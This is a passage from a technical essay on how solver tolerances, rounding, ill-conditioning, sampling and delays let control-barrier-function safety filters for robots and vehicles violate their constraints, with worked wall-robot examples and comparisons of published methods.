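HardNet++ has the best plans and the smallest inequality violations, but the violations are not zero even after 500 iterations. A plan's error in satisfying the equations of motion may matter more than its size suggests. The vehicle will not exactly follow a plan that breaks those equations, so it may hit an obstacle that the planned path clears. Πnet avoids this error in the problems it can handle, because its outputs satisfy the equalities even when it stops early.

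The theorem probably does not cover this run either. Each position equation contains two successive positions, with coefficients 1 and −1, so L is at least 2 as the constraints are written. The theorem then requires ε > 1, but the experiment used ε = 0.3. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the iterations may still converge, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Is the output "feasible by design"?

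Grontas and colleagues call Πnet's outputs "feasible-by-design" and write that the projection layer's output always lies in the constraint set. This is true of the exact projection, but they acknowledge that a finite number of iterations may not produce it. They base the phrase on the convergence rate, since enough iterations bring the output arbitrarily close to the true projection. They also argue that reducing violations below 0.00001, which solver developers already regard as high accuracy, has little benefit.

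The reply is mathematically correct, and it distinguishes Πnet from a network trained with a penalty, whose violations do not shrink however long it runs. But an output can be arbitrarily close to the projection and still be infeasible, because the projection lies on the boundary whenever the layer has to correct an output. In the hand-worked example, every output violates the constraint. "Feasible in the limit" would be a more accurate name. Goertzen and colleagues more carefully claim constraint satisfaction only "to arbitrary tolerance".

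"Enough iterations" is also hard to guarantee in a controller, because the control period limits how many the solver can run. The designer would need to know in advance how large the violation can be within that limit. This is easy for the robot: if the policy never proposes more than 1 m/s, dual gradient ascent with η = 0.2 leaves a violation of at most 0.8ᵏ m/s after k iterations, wherever the robot is. Πnet's automatic tuning instead picks the iteration count by testing the layer on 150 sample problems, with random points in place of the network's outputs. That is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it doesn't bound the violation for a problem outside the sample or for a network output much further from the feasible set than the random points were.

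## How large a violation do tolerances and rounding allow?

Even a solver that has time to finish returns an approximate answer. It stops once the remaining error is below a *tolerance*, and it returns the status "solved" even if the action slightly violates a constraint. The violation is usually a fraction of a millimetre, but some choices of units, constraints and inputs make it far larger.

### What "solved" means

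QP solvers usually check two errors. The primal residual is the largest constraint residual, and the dual residual is the amount by which the gradients in the KKT conditions fail to balance. *ODYN* (2026), a solver for robotics, accepts each residual once it is at most

ε_abs + ε_rel × (the largest term in the equations concerned),

where ε_abs is the *absolute tolerance* and ε_rel the *relative tolerance*. *PIQP* (2023) also checks the duality gap, which compares the cost of the answer with a bound computed from the multipliers, because solvers without this check return inaccurate answers to some standard test problems. Only the primal residual matters for safety, since a safe action need not be the optimal one.

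Default tolerances differ between solvers by five orders of magnitude or more. OSQP's *Solver settings* lists 0.001 for both the absolute and relative tolerances, while PREDICT-EPFL's PIQP documentation lists 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. This fits the higher accuracy of interior-point methods (PIQP) compared with operator splitting (OSQP).

When one program mixes quantities of very different sizes, the relative tolerance can allow large violations of the limits on the small ones. Suppose the robot near the wall also has a gripper, and the same QP sets its grip force, currently 200 newtons. With OSQP's defaults, the tolerance becomes 0.001 + 0.001 × 200 = 0.201. This tolerance applies to every row, so the robot may exceed its speed limit by 0.2 m/s and OSQP will still return the status "solved". Expressing the force in kilonewtons reduces the tolerance to about 0.0012.

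The tolerance also depends on how an engineer enters the limits, even when the mathematical problem is the same. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) points out that OSQP treats limits on single variables as extra rows, and that its stopping test depends on whether every variable gets a row or only the limited ones. If the grip force has no limit, leaving out its row removes the 200 from the test and makes the tolerance for the wall about 200 times stricter.

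The violation that an absolute tolerance allows also depends on the units. If the engineer measures speed in kilometres per second, a tolerance of 0.001 is 1 m/s, and the policy's unfiltered proposal passes the primal test at any distance from the wall. Many solvers rescale the constraints internally to converge faster. According to RDocumentation's *osqpSettings*, OSQP does this by default but still tests the residuals in the original units, so the engineer can interpret the tolerance as a physical quantity.

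A "solved" status can be misleading in two other ways. Some iterative layers stop when successive iterates barely differ, a test that doesn't measure violation. The slow dual gradient method of the previous section removes 2% of the violation per iteration, so an iterate that changes by only 0.005 m/s can still be 0.25 m/s over the limit. A solver can also report an infeasible problem as solved. If one constraint requires u ≤ 0.2 and another requires u ≥ 0.2005, then u = 0.20025 violates each by only 0.00025, well within OSQP's default tolerance.

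OSQP's *The solver* describes an optional remedy called polishing, which guesses which constraints are active and solves one more linear system for them. If the guess is correct, the answer is highly accurate. Otherwise, OSQP returns the original answer. Polishing succeeds more often when the tolerances are tight, but meeting tight tolerances can take very many iterations, so polishing is of limited help to a controller with little time to compute.

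### From a residual to a distance

In the wall example the residual is an error in speed. Suppose the solver always returns e m/s more than the limit allows, so that u = 2h + e. Then

dh/dt = −2h − e.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −e/2, so the robot settles e/2 metres past the wall. This treats the wall as a line the robot can cross. If the wall is solid, the robot hits it at e m/s. The 10 ms control period doesn't change where the robot settles, because h(next) = 0.98h − 0.01e has the same resting point.

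Starting 10 cm from the wall with e = 0.001 m/s, the robot reaches the wall in about 2.7 seconds and settles 0.5 mm past it. With e = 0.1 m/s, it covers the same distance in 0.55 seconds and settles 5 cm past the wall. The table applies the same formula to some real settings, counting only the absolute tolerance.

| Setting | Tolerance | Distance past the wall |
|---|---|---|
| PIQP default | 0.00000001 | 5 nanometres |
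| Yun and colleagues, ground vehicle | 0.0001 | 0.05 mm |
| Yun and colleagues, quadrotor | 0.0005 | 0.25 mm |
| OSQP default | 0.001 | 0.5 mm |

These are worst cases because they assume the error always has the same sign and the largest size allowed. If the sign were random in each period, the typical deviation would be about e/20 instead of e/2. But a method that approaches the limit from outside errs on the unsafe side every time, so its errors don't cancel.

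Yun and colleagues use α(h) = 4h for their safety constraints, while the wall example uses 2h. By the same reasoning, the quadrotor's tolerance would let it rise about 0.13 mm above the ceiling. This is only an estimate of scale, because their constraints apply along a simulated backup path. The quadrotor never crossed the ceiling in tests, but the flights lasted only about 2.1 seconds and it was near the ceiling for only part of that time, so a small error perhaps had little time to build up.

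Relative tolerances would matter more on this machine because its thrust command can reach 39 m/s². At that value, OSQP's default settings would allow a residual of about 0.04, 80 times the tolerance that Yun and colleagues chose. The same estimate then gives a violation of a centimetre.

### The general bound

For any barrier function, a residual of at most e means that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − e.

Let γ be the positive number for which α(−γ) = −e. If h ever falls to −γ, the right-hand side is zero and h can fall no further. A machine that starts safe therefore keeps h ≥ −γ. When α(h) = kh, this is

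h ≥ −e/k.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced the theory behind this bound. A system is *input-to-state safe* if a bounded disturbance to its action leaves it in a slightly enlarged safe set. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds that the enlarged set must grow with the disturbance and equal the original set when the disturbance is zero. Solver error is one such disturbance. Actuator error is another, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the theory to humanoid robots because real actuators never carry out a command exactly.

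A smaller factor k allows a larger violation. A designer who wants gentle braking might choose α(h) = 0.2h, so that the robot starts to slow down 5 metres from the wall. A residual of 0.001 m/s then allows a violation of 5 mm instead of 0.5 mm. In layers that learn α, training can change how large a violation a fixed tolerance allows.

The action often affects h only through an acceleration, and the constraint then has two factors. In the flight simulation of Autenrieb and colleagues, the control surfaces change the aircraft's angular acceleration, while the limit applies to its angle of attack. The factors there are 2 and 3, so a persistent residual of e lets the angle exceed its limit by at most e/(2 × 3) = e/6. For e = 0.001 rad/s², the excess is at most 0.00017 radians, compared with a limit of 0.24 radians.

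### When the bound fails

The bound needs a γ with α(−γ) = −e, and for some choices of α no such γ exists. For example, if the residual is 0.1 m/s and α levels off at −0.05 m/s however far the robot is past the wall, the robot keeps moving farther past it at 0.05 m/s or more. The 2018 theory therefore covers disturbances only up to a certain size.

The layer must also be able to push the machine back once it is outside the safe set, so the optimization problem must be feasible there. Designs with a backup policy are weak in this respect because they guarantee feasibility only in states from which that policy can recover safely. If a solver error takes the machine a tenth of a millimetre out of that region, the problem may well remain feasible, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

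How far a violation of h puts the machine inside an obstacle depends on how h is defined. For a round obstacle of radius r, designers often use h = d² − r², where d is the distance from the centre. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, also tried higher powers, which make the protected region more like a box but made training slower and numerically less stable. If r = 0.35 m, the size in most of their problems, a violation of 0.0005 in h puts the machine 0.7 mm inside the obstacle with squares. With fourth powers, the same violation puts it about 3 mm inside when it approaches along an axis, because h changes more slowly near the boundary.

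The tolerance limits the residual only if the solver meets it. A run that stops at an iteration cap, such as the 30 iterations Yun and colleagues allow, can leave a residual of any size, so the controller has to check the residual.

### Ill-conditioning and single precision

Most solvers work by solving linear systems, and some systems magnify small errors. The equations

x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001

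have the solution (1, 1). Changing the last number to 2.002 moves the solution to (0, 2). The *condition number* measures this sensitivity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest *singular value* of the matrix, which are the greatest and least factors by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For these equations it is about 4,000. A system with a large condition number is *ill-conditioned*, and one whose smallest singular value is zero is *singular*, with no unique solution.

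The old answer (1, 1) is far from the new solution but violates the new equations by only 0.001. So an inaccurate action can still have a small residual, and safety depends on the residual. Ill-conditioning does more damage when it prevents the solver from converging or corrupts the gradients during training.

Rounding errors are larger when arithmetic uses fewer digits. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number (single precision) about 7. As a rule of thumb, a condition number of 100,000 means losing five digits of accuracy, which leaves two in single precision. Neural networks usually run in single precision, so an optimization layer inside one often does too. PREDICT-EPFL warns that PIQP's default settings can cause convergence problems in single precision and recommends looser tolerances. Two different 32-bit numbers just below 1 differ by at least 0.00000006,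 which is more than PIQP's default absolute tolerance.

Rounding can also make the constraint inaccurate before the solver starts. Suppose a robot stores its position and the wall's as 32-bit floating-point numbers, in metres from a point 10 km away. Neighbouring numbers of that size are about 1 mm apart, so the computed distance to the wall can be wrong by a millimetre. The solver's residual does not include this error, because it is calculated from the inaccurate limit.

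### Solver failures in large quadcopter problems

Li and colleagues trained controllers for groups of up to 100 simulated quadcopters that must fly around three obstacles. The layer solves a barrier-function QP at each of 50 time steps. For comparison, they used CVXPY Layers, a standard library that, like OptNet, differentiates the conditions that hold at the exact solution. Its solver, SCS, had a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 1,000 iterations.

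As the problems grew, the library repeatedly produced infeasibility warnings and solver failures. Li and colleagues then relaxed the program so that the action could exceed each constraint by an amount δ, with a penalty of 10,000 per unit of δ. The relaxed program always has a solution, but any positive δ violates the original constraint.

| Quadcopters | State variables | Action variables | CVXPY Layers | CVXPY Layers, relaxed | Li and colleagues' layer |
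|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 20 | failed | trained | trained |
| 30 | 360 | 120 | failed | failed | trained |
| 100 | 1,200 | 400 | failed | failed | trained |

Li and colleagues blame an ill-conditioned linear system in the backward pass. Small errors in the gradient at one time step multiply as training passes them back through the whole flight. This is plausible, and they ruled out a badly chosen learning rate by trying several, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. With 100 quadcopters, the library also exceeded the 16 GB limit on graphics memory. In every problem, SCS had at most 1,000 iterations to reach a stopping threshold of 0.001, while their own layer had up to 5,000 to reach a looser threshold of 0.005, so some of the failures may have come from a forward solve that ran out of iterations.

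The solver may also have allowed larger violations than the stated tolerance suggests. The original version of SCS, described in *Conic Optimization via Operator Splitting and Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding* (2013), multiplies the tolerance by 1 + ‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of the vector of limits. With 100 quadcopters and three obstacles, there are 300 obstacle constraints. If every limit were 1, a tolerance of 0.001 would become 0.018, and the solver could violate a single constraint by that full amount. Later versions use a rule like PIQP's, which takes the largest entry instead of the length.

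Li and colleagues' layer avoids solving the linear system by using an approximate gradient that requires no matrix inverse, but its results are somewhat worse. In a test with 50 simpler vehicles, it ended with a terminal cost of 0.75, against 0.13 for CVXPY Layers. They acknowledge that CVXPY Layers is often good enough for small problems.

Yun and colleagues use a milder approximation. In the exact solution, the product of each constraint's multiplier and its slack is zero. They aim for a product of 0.01 in the backward pass, which smooths the abrupt change when a constraint becomes active. In the wall example at h = 0.1 m, the gradient becomes about 0.015 instead of 0, which gives training a weak signal about the policy's proposal without changing the action the machine carries out.

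### Inputs that make the equations singular

In some networks, the learned part also produces the constraints. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) showed that certain inputs to such a network make the matrix of the layer's equality constraints singular or nearly so. The solver then returns NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. They demonstrated this on synthetic data, a Sudoku variant and a speed planner for a self-driving car. The speed planner could fail even without an attacker. An ordinary safety filter is less exposed to this failure because the network supplies only the nominal action, and the constraints come from the machine's state.

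Their defence limits the condition number before the solver runs:

1. Compute the singular values of the constraint matrix A.
2. Choose a bound B and raise every singular value below σ_max/B to that level, where σ_max is the largest one.
3. Rebuild the matrix from the new values and give the result, A′, to the solver.

The condition number of A′ is at most B. With B = 100, the defended version of the two equations above has the solution (1, 1) for the first set of numbers. For the second set, its solution is about (0.975, 1.025), while the exact solution jumps to (0, 2). With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, no attack produced a NaN in the defended networks. The extra step took less time than the optimization.

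The solver now enforces a different constraint, though. Wong and colleagues prove that A′ differs from A by at most σ_max/B. An action u that satisfies A′u = b exactly can therefore violate the original equations by up to

(σ_max/B) × ‖u‖.

If σ_max and the size of the action are both 1, then B = 100 allows a residual of 0.01, or 5 mm in the wall example, and B = 2 allows 0.5, or 25 cm. In the speed planner, B = 2 gave the lowest average loss, so the worst case may be rare. But a small B is a poor choice for a safety constraint unless the designer also accounts for the changed matrix. Wong and colleagues give a similar bound, κ/B, on the relative error in the solution, where κ is the condition number of A, but this bound is useless when A is nearly singular.

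A NaN is easy to detect if the check is written correctly. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects an action when "residual > tolerance" will accept one whose residual is NaN. The program should instead accept an action only when "residual ≤ tolerance". Wong and colleagues also found software faults that are harder to notice, in which a library returned an ordinary-looking answer that was wrong or violated the constraints.

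### An exact filter with a rounding check

For a filter with a single barrier constraint, an engineer can avoid convergence tolerances. In the filter of Autenrieb and colleagues, the cost weights each actuator separately and the constraint is aᵀu ≥ b. Their feasibility test, described earlier, is b ≤ M, where M is the largest value of aᵀu within the actuator limits.

If the nominal action, clipped to the actuator limits, already satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it. Otherwise the filter has to find one number, the multiplier λ of the constraint. For a given λ, each actuator's command is

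uᵢ = vᵢ + λaᵢ/wᵢ, clipped to its limits,

where wᵢ is the actuator's weight. As λ grows from zero, aᵀu never decreases, and it follows straight lines between *breakpoints*, where an actuator reaches or leaves a limit. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and goes through them in order until aᵀu reaches b. With n actuators there are at most 2n breakpoints, or n if the nominal action is within the limits.

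Take a = (1, 2), limits of ±1 on both actuators, a nominal action of zero and unit weights. Then M = 3. For b = 2.8:

1. At first u = (λ, 2λ), so aᵀu = 5λ.
2. At λ = 0.5 the second actuator reaches its limit, with aᵀu = 2.5. This is not enough.
3. From there only the first actuator moves, and aᵀu rises by 1 per unit of λ. It reaches 2.8 at λ = 0.8.

The answer is (0.8, 1). For b = 3.1 the problem is infeasible, because 3.1 > M.

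A common shortcut is to apply the formula for one constraint without the limits, then clip the result. Here the formula gives (0.56, 1.12), which clips to (0.56, 1), so aᵀu is 2.56, a violation of 0.24. Autenrieb and colleagues' second algorithm removes this violation by holding the second actuator at 1 and applying the remaining correction to the first, which gives (0.8, 1) in two passes. The algorithm needs at most n passes, but it works only when the nominal action is within the limits.

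Both algorithms are exact on paper, but a computer rounds. A computed value of aᵀu − b can come out as zero or more when the true value is slightly negative. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose a separate check with *interval arithmetic*, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every result, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The true value always lies between them. The check has three outcomes:

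- **Verified feasible.** The lower bound on aᵀu − b is zero or more, and the action is provably within the actuator limits. If the first candidate fails, the filter can try the action that attains M, which satisfies the constraint by the widest margin.
- **Verified infeasible.** The upper bound on M − b is negative, so no action can satisfy the constraint.
- **Unresolved.** The arithmetic is too coarse to prove either.

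With b = 2.8, the second candidate is (1, 1), which has a margin of 0.2. With b = 3.1, M − b is about −0.1. Rounding errors are too small to change the sign in either case. The third case, a = (0.1, 0.7) and b = 0.8, is unresolved. In exact arithmetic, (1, 1) satisfies this constraint with equality. But a computer cannot store these decimals exactly, and in 64-bit arithmetic the interval for M − b runs from about −10⁻¹⁶ to 0, which proves neither feasibility nor infeasibility.

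The benchmark contains 2,560 random problems with 4, 8, 16 or 32 actuators. Of these, 1,920 are feasible and 640 are not. The test is deliberately hard. In a third of the feasible problems b equals M, in another third b is just below M, and in the infeasible problems b exceeds M by only about one part in 100 million.

| Method | Feasible problems solved | Median time, 32 actuators |
|---|---|---|
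| Breakpoint algorithm | 1,920 of 1,920 | 0.054 ms |
| MATLAB active-set | 1,920 of 1,920 | 0.514 ms |
| MATLAB interior-point | 1,913 of 1,920 | 0.524 ms |

The breakpoint algorithm also identified all 640 infeasible problems. The largest violation among its answers was 5.63 × 10⁻¹². In the wall example, that is about 3 trillionths of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The interior-point method could not compute a search direction in five of its seven failures.

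Rounding alone therefore does not endanger the robot. The interval check is more useful for distinguishing an infeasible problem from a numerical failure, and for engineers who have to prove that a constraint holds. The benchmark used ordinary residual checks, so it does not show how often the interval check would leave a problem unresolved, but it probably would for many of the 640 problems with b = M.

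The method's main limitation is that it handles only one constraint. The quadrotor of Yun and colleagues has at least 110, and the breakpoint algorithm does not extend to them. The interval check does extend to them, because it only has to evaluate each row for a given action, whichever solver produced that action. For the largest quadrotor program, with 312 rows and four unknowns, this takes 1,248 multiplications. The check would reject any action with a positive residual, including many that the solver reports as "solved", so the designer would have to give the solver slightly stricter constraints than the machine needs. It would also certify only that the action satisfies the constraints as stored in the computer, not that the model and measurements behind them are accurate.

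## What does a late action cost?

The barrier theorem assumes continuous time, but a real filter measures the state, takes time to compute an action, and applies it until the next one is ready. So even an exact solution is computed for a state that the machine has already left by the time it acts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists consistent timing, fresh state estimates, and a correct optimization as conditions for a safety filter.

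An action can be out of date because the machine holds it for a whole control period, because the solver takes time to compute it, or because the solver occasionally misses a deadline and leaves the old action in place. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to analyze them separately.

### Holding an action between samples

Take the robot near the wall again, with an active constraint and an exact solver. It sets its speed to u = 2h and holds that speed for t seconds. Its distance from the wall is then

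h(1 − 2t),

which reaches zero after 0.5 s. With continuous solving the distance would be h × e^(−2t), which never reaches zero. Half a second is 50 control periods of 10 ms, so this robot has plenty of time.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to work closer to the wall and chooses u ≤ 20h, so that it can drive at 1 m/s until it is 5 cm away. If the robot holds an action at this limit, its distance after t seconds is h(1 − 20t), and it reaches the wall after 0.05 s, or five periods. The action was meant to last one period, so the robot reaches the wall after four missed updates in a row.

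For a constraint u ≤ kh, the time to contact is 1/k seconds at any distance, because the robot drives faster when it is farther away. A large k limits the damage from solver tolerances but leaves less time before contact if an action is late.

If every update arrives on time, h(next) = (1 − kT)h after one period of length T. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that this is safe. If each sample of h is at least γ times the previous one, with γ between 0 and 1, then after n periods h is at least γⁿ times its nonnegative starting value, so it never becomes negative. For the two robots, γ = 1 − kT is 0.98 and 0.8.

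### A margin for the time between samples

Most machines are less simple than the robot, and h may dip below zero between two safe samples. The usual correction is to demand a little more at each sample:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ν.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* derives several values for the margin ν. One is

ν = lTΔ,

where Δ is the greatest speed at which the state can change and l bounds how much the constraint changes per unit of state. The state moves by at most TΔ in one period, so the constraint shifts by at most lTΔ. For the original robot l = 2, Δ = 1 m/s and T = 0.01 s, so ν is 0.02 m/s. The rule becomes u ≤ 2h − 0.02, and the robot stops 1 cm from the wall, which is the distance it covers in one period at full speed.

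That is more than this robot needs. A better margin uses a bound η on how fast dh/dt can fall while the action stays constant:

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with γ between 0 and 1.

At a time τ into the period, h is then at least (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ), where h₀ is its value at the last sample. Both terms are nonnegative until the next sample, so h stays nonnegative too. The robot's speed is constant within a period, so η = 0 and the margin is zero. With γ = 0.02, the rule is exactly u ≤ 2h₀.

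The choice of margin makes a large difference in practice. The same paper computes how much of the safe set each margin excludes, at best, for a simulated wheeled vehicle steering around an obstacle of radius 10. The table compares these margins with an earlier bound that grows exponentially with the period.

| Margin | T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s | T = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
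| lTΔ | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| ½Tη | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

All three bounds guarantee safety, but at a period of 0.1 s the exponential bound would be too conservative for the vehicle to enter any room. The loss from ½Tη shrinks with the square of the period, so a loop ten times faster loses a hundredth as much. In a test with a corridor 0.3 units wide and a period of 0.1 s, the vehicle got through only with the ½Tη margin, and it stopped when using the best of the others.

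A designer can also leave the margin out and accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the machine stays in a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding the action is small enough, much as it does when the solver residual is small.

### Violations and chattering in experiments

In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulated a Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary barrier filter kept it within that limit at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 updates per second and also when the simulation included a 30 ms delay. A filter with a margin for sampling and sensor noise kept the Segway safe.

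Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, ran a similar test on a real Segway with a third wheel, so it did not have to balance. The vehicle had to stay within 3 m of the origin while the nominal action was always full current. Gurriet computed one protected region for a loop period of 0.01 s and another for 0.1 s. With the 0.01 s region, the vehicle stayed inside when the loop period was shorter than 0.01 s but left when it was 0.1 s. With the 0.1 s region, it stayed inside at every rate tested. The margin therefore works on hardware, but only if the loop period is no longer than the designer assumed.

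Even a short period can leave problems in states where the action has almost no immediate effect on h. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies such states using a small quadrotor that must not fall to the floor, with an ellipse in height and vertical speed as its safe set. When the vertical speed is zero, thrust changes the speed at once but changes h only afterwards. The constraint row is then zero, so the filter passes any thrust. A filter that solved continuously would correct an unsafe thrust immediately, but a sampled filter lets it run for a full period and then has to correct hard. This makes the command jump back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*.

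In simulation, even with a 1 ms period, the filter's commands ranged from −3.20 to 2.04 while the policy output a constant −0.1, and the system left the safe set. On the real quadrotor, with a period of 0.167 s, the filter changed the thrust by between −14% and +37% of the quadrotor's weight, and it again left the safe set.

Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies on the quadrotor:

- A penalty that pulls the command towards a known safe action wherever the constraint row is small. Some chattering remained, but the corrections shrank to at most 2% of the weight and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set.
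- Rotating the ellipse so that the quadrotor passes through the problem states harmlessly. There was no chattering and no violation, but the designer has to check that the rotated set is still valid.
- Replacing the ellipse with a polygon whose sides all respond to thrust. The chattering stopped. The quadrotor briefly left the polygon but not the original ellipse, and the polygon gives up a large part of the original set.

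I think the choice of h is as much to blame as the sampling. This kind of ellipse doesn't strictly meet the definition of a control barrier function, which requires that the action be able to influence h everywhere. But the mistake is easy to make, and continuous-time analysis may not reveal it.

### Computing delay

So far each action has taken effect at the moment of measurement. Suppose instead that it takes effect one or two periods later. The table shows the robot's distance from the wall in millimetres, starting from 5 cm, under the steep constraint u ≤ 20h.

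| Time (ms) | No delay | One period | Two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 16 | 12 |
| 60 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 70 | 10.5 | 6.1 | hits the wall |

With a delay of two periods, the robot hits the wall at 0.24 m/s, even though the solver returns exact solutions and meets every deadline. With a delay of one period, it gets closer than it should but doesn't touch the wall. If the filter updated continuously and only the delay mattered, the robot would stay clear as long as k times the delay was at most 1/e, or about 0.37. That allows a delay of 184 ms for the gentle constraint and 18 ms for the steep one.

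One remedy is a larger margin. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, point out that a delay T does damage in two places. The old action stays in force while the solver works, and the new action then lands on a state that has changed since the measurement. If the constraint residual can grow at a rate of at most a under the old action and b under the new one, the filter needs a margin δ with

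(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas.

Here κ is a small reserve and δ_feas is the largest margin that leaves the problem feasible in every safe state. For the original robot, the limit 2h can fall by at most 2 m/s per second, so a = b = 2. With a computing time of 10 ms, the margin must be just over 0.04 m/s, which makes the robot stop 2 cm from the wall. Gurriet similarly reasons that the margin must cover the computing time plus one full period, because the measurement is that old when the action ends.

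The upper limit δ_feas also caps the solving time. In a simulated spacecraft approach, Ogri and colleagues used T = 50 ms and a = b = 0.134, and found δ_feas = 0.0163. With their reserve of 0.001, the two ends of the inequality meet at about 57 ms, so a solver 15% slower would leave no usable margin.

The filter broke the barrier condition during the approach only without the margin. The spacecraft stayed in the safe set either way, so this simulation supports the mathematics more than it shows a danger. Starting a new solve only when the old action was close to losing its margin or had drifted too far from the nominal one also cut the number of solves over two minutes from 2,401 to 142.

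### Predicting where the action will land

If the delay is known, the filter can avoid most of this loss by solving for the state in which the action will take effect. Singletary, Chen and Ames do this for a delay of n periods:

1. Store the last n actions, which the controller has already sent but the machine has not yet carried out.
2. Measure the state and simulate the machine forward through those n actions.
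3. Solve the QP at the predicted state.
4. Add the new action to the store and drop the oldest.

The constraints remain linear in the action, so the problem is still a QP, and the only extra work is the simulation. With a two-period delay, the steep-constraint robot measures 7 cm and subtracts the 2 cm it is already committed to. It solves the QP with h = 5 cm, then with h = 4 cm in the next period, and follows the "no delay" column of the table exactly.

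No filter can change actions already sent, so the machine must be safe for the first n periods without help. The prediction must also be right. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with and without prediction in a simulated cruise control with a 1.2 s delay. The car started at 20 m/s with a target speed of 24 m/s, 105 m behind a car travelling at 14 m/s. A filter that ignored the delay violated both the following distance and the acceleration limit. With prediction, the car braked exactly as it would have without a delay, and both constraints held.

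When the controller assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car violated the following distance again. An extra margin that grows near the boundary restored the following distance. A delay of 1.2 s is far longer than most QP solves take, so the result applies more to slow actuators and networks than to solvers. But underestimating a solver's delay can also cause safety violations.

Predicting the machine's own motion isn't enough when obstacles move too. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) notes that earlier work on prediction had left out moving obstacles. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) allows for this motion by adding 2v_max τ to the required distance between two vehicles, where v_max is their top speed and τ is a time allowance. The factor of 2 covers vehicles driving straight at each other. At 1 m/s, a τ of 20 ms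 adds 4 cm. In the paper's simulation of an intersection with network timing faults, a filter with this added distance avoided the crash that occurred with a standard time-dependent filter.

Prediction works best when the delay is constant, but solving times vary. Ogri and colleagues make the delay constant by holding any solution that is ready early and applying it at a fixed time. Some actions are then applied later than they could be, but the designer can plan for the delay, provided that the solver always finishes in time.

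### Missed deadlines

When the solver doesn't finish in time, the actuators still need a command. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes the common outcome, in which the actuator reuses the previous command because it is still in the output buffer. The main alternative is to send zero.

Whether it is safer to hold the last action or send zero depends on what the action means. In the wall example u is a speed, so zero stops the robot and holding carries it towards the wall. If u were an acceleration, holding could be safer. Suppose the robot is 10 cm from the wall, moving at 0.4 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², which stops it in 8 cm. Holding the last action stops the robot before the wall. Sending zero releases the brake, and the robot hits the wall a quarter of a second later, still moving at 0.4 m/s. Holding for too long is also unsafe, because after the stop the same acceleration drives the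 robot backwards. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) therefore models how a miss is handled as well as the pattern of misses. Designers can also prepare a better action than either of these.

A control task is *weakly hard* if it misses at most m deadlines in any K consecutive periods. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) uses this model and assumes that the machine holds its last action after a miss. For the robot, the worst case is m misses in a row, which leaves

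h(1 − (m + 1)kT).

With the steep constraint, three misses leave 20% of the distance and four leave none. With the gentle constraint, 48 misses still leave 2%. K makes no difference to this robot because, as long as each run of misses leaves some distance, it doesn't matter how soon the next run begins.

Much of the literature on weakly hard control proves stability, meaning that the system returns to its target. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) treats missed deadlines as a delay of at most R/T periods, rounded up, where R is the longest time the task can take and T is the length of a period. It adds the past actions to the state and, for a known pattern of misses, tests whether the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices lie within the unit circle. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) extends stability analysis to nonlinear systems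 that occasionally run without feedback.

Stability does not rule out a collision. Suppose the steep-constraint robot misses six updates after every one that arrives. Each cycle multiplies h by 1 − 7 × 0.2 = −0.4. This eigenvalue is inside the unit circle, so the loop is stable, but a robot that starts a cycle 10 mm from the wall ends it 4 mm past the wall. A safety proof needs a bound on the state at every step. Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, come closer to providing one by reducing the system to a one-dimensional description, from which a controller can compute a bound on the worst-case state while it runs. A designer could then check that bound against the constraints.

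### More iterations or a shorter period

With fixed computing power, an engineer can either run more iterations per solve or solve more often. More iterations reduce the residual but make the action older. Suppose each iteration of the dual gradient method from earlier takes 0.5 ms, the solver starts from scratch each time, and one solve fills each period. With n iterations per solve, the period is T = 0.0005n seconds, and an action is up to 2T old when the next one replaces it.

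At a top speed of 1 m/s, the robot can travel 2T metres in that time. The truncated solve lets it go a further e/(2(1 − e)) metres, where e = 0.8ⁿ. If the filter subtracts both from the measured distance, the robot cannot hit the wall. The table gives the distance the filter has to subtract.

| Iterations | Period | For the old state | For the truncated solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 ms | 0.5 cm | 24.4 cm | 24.9 cm |
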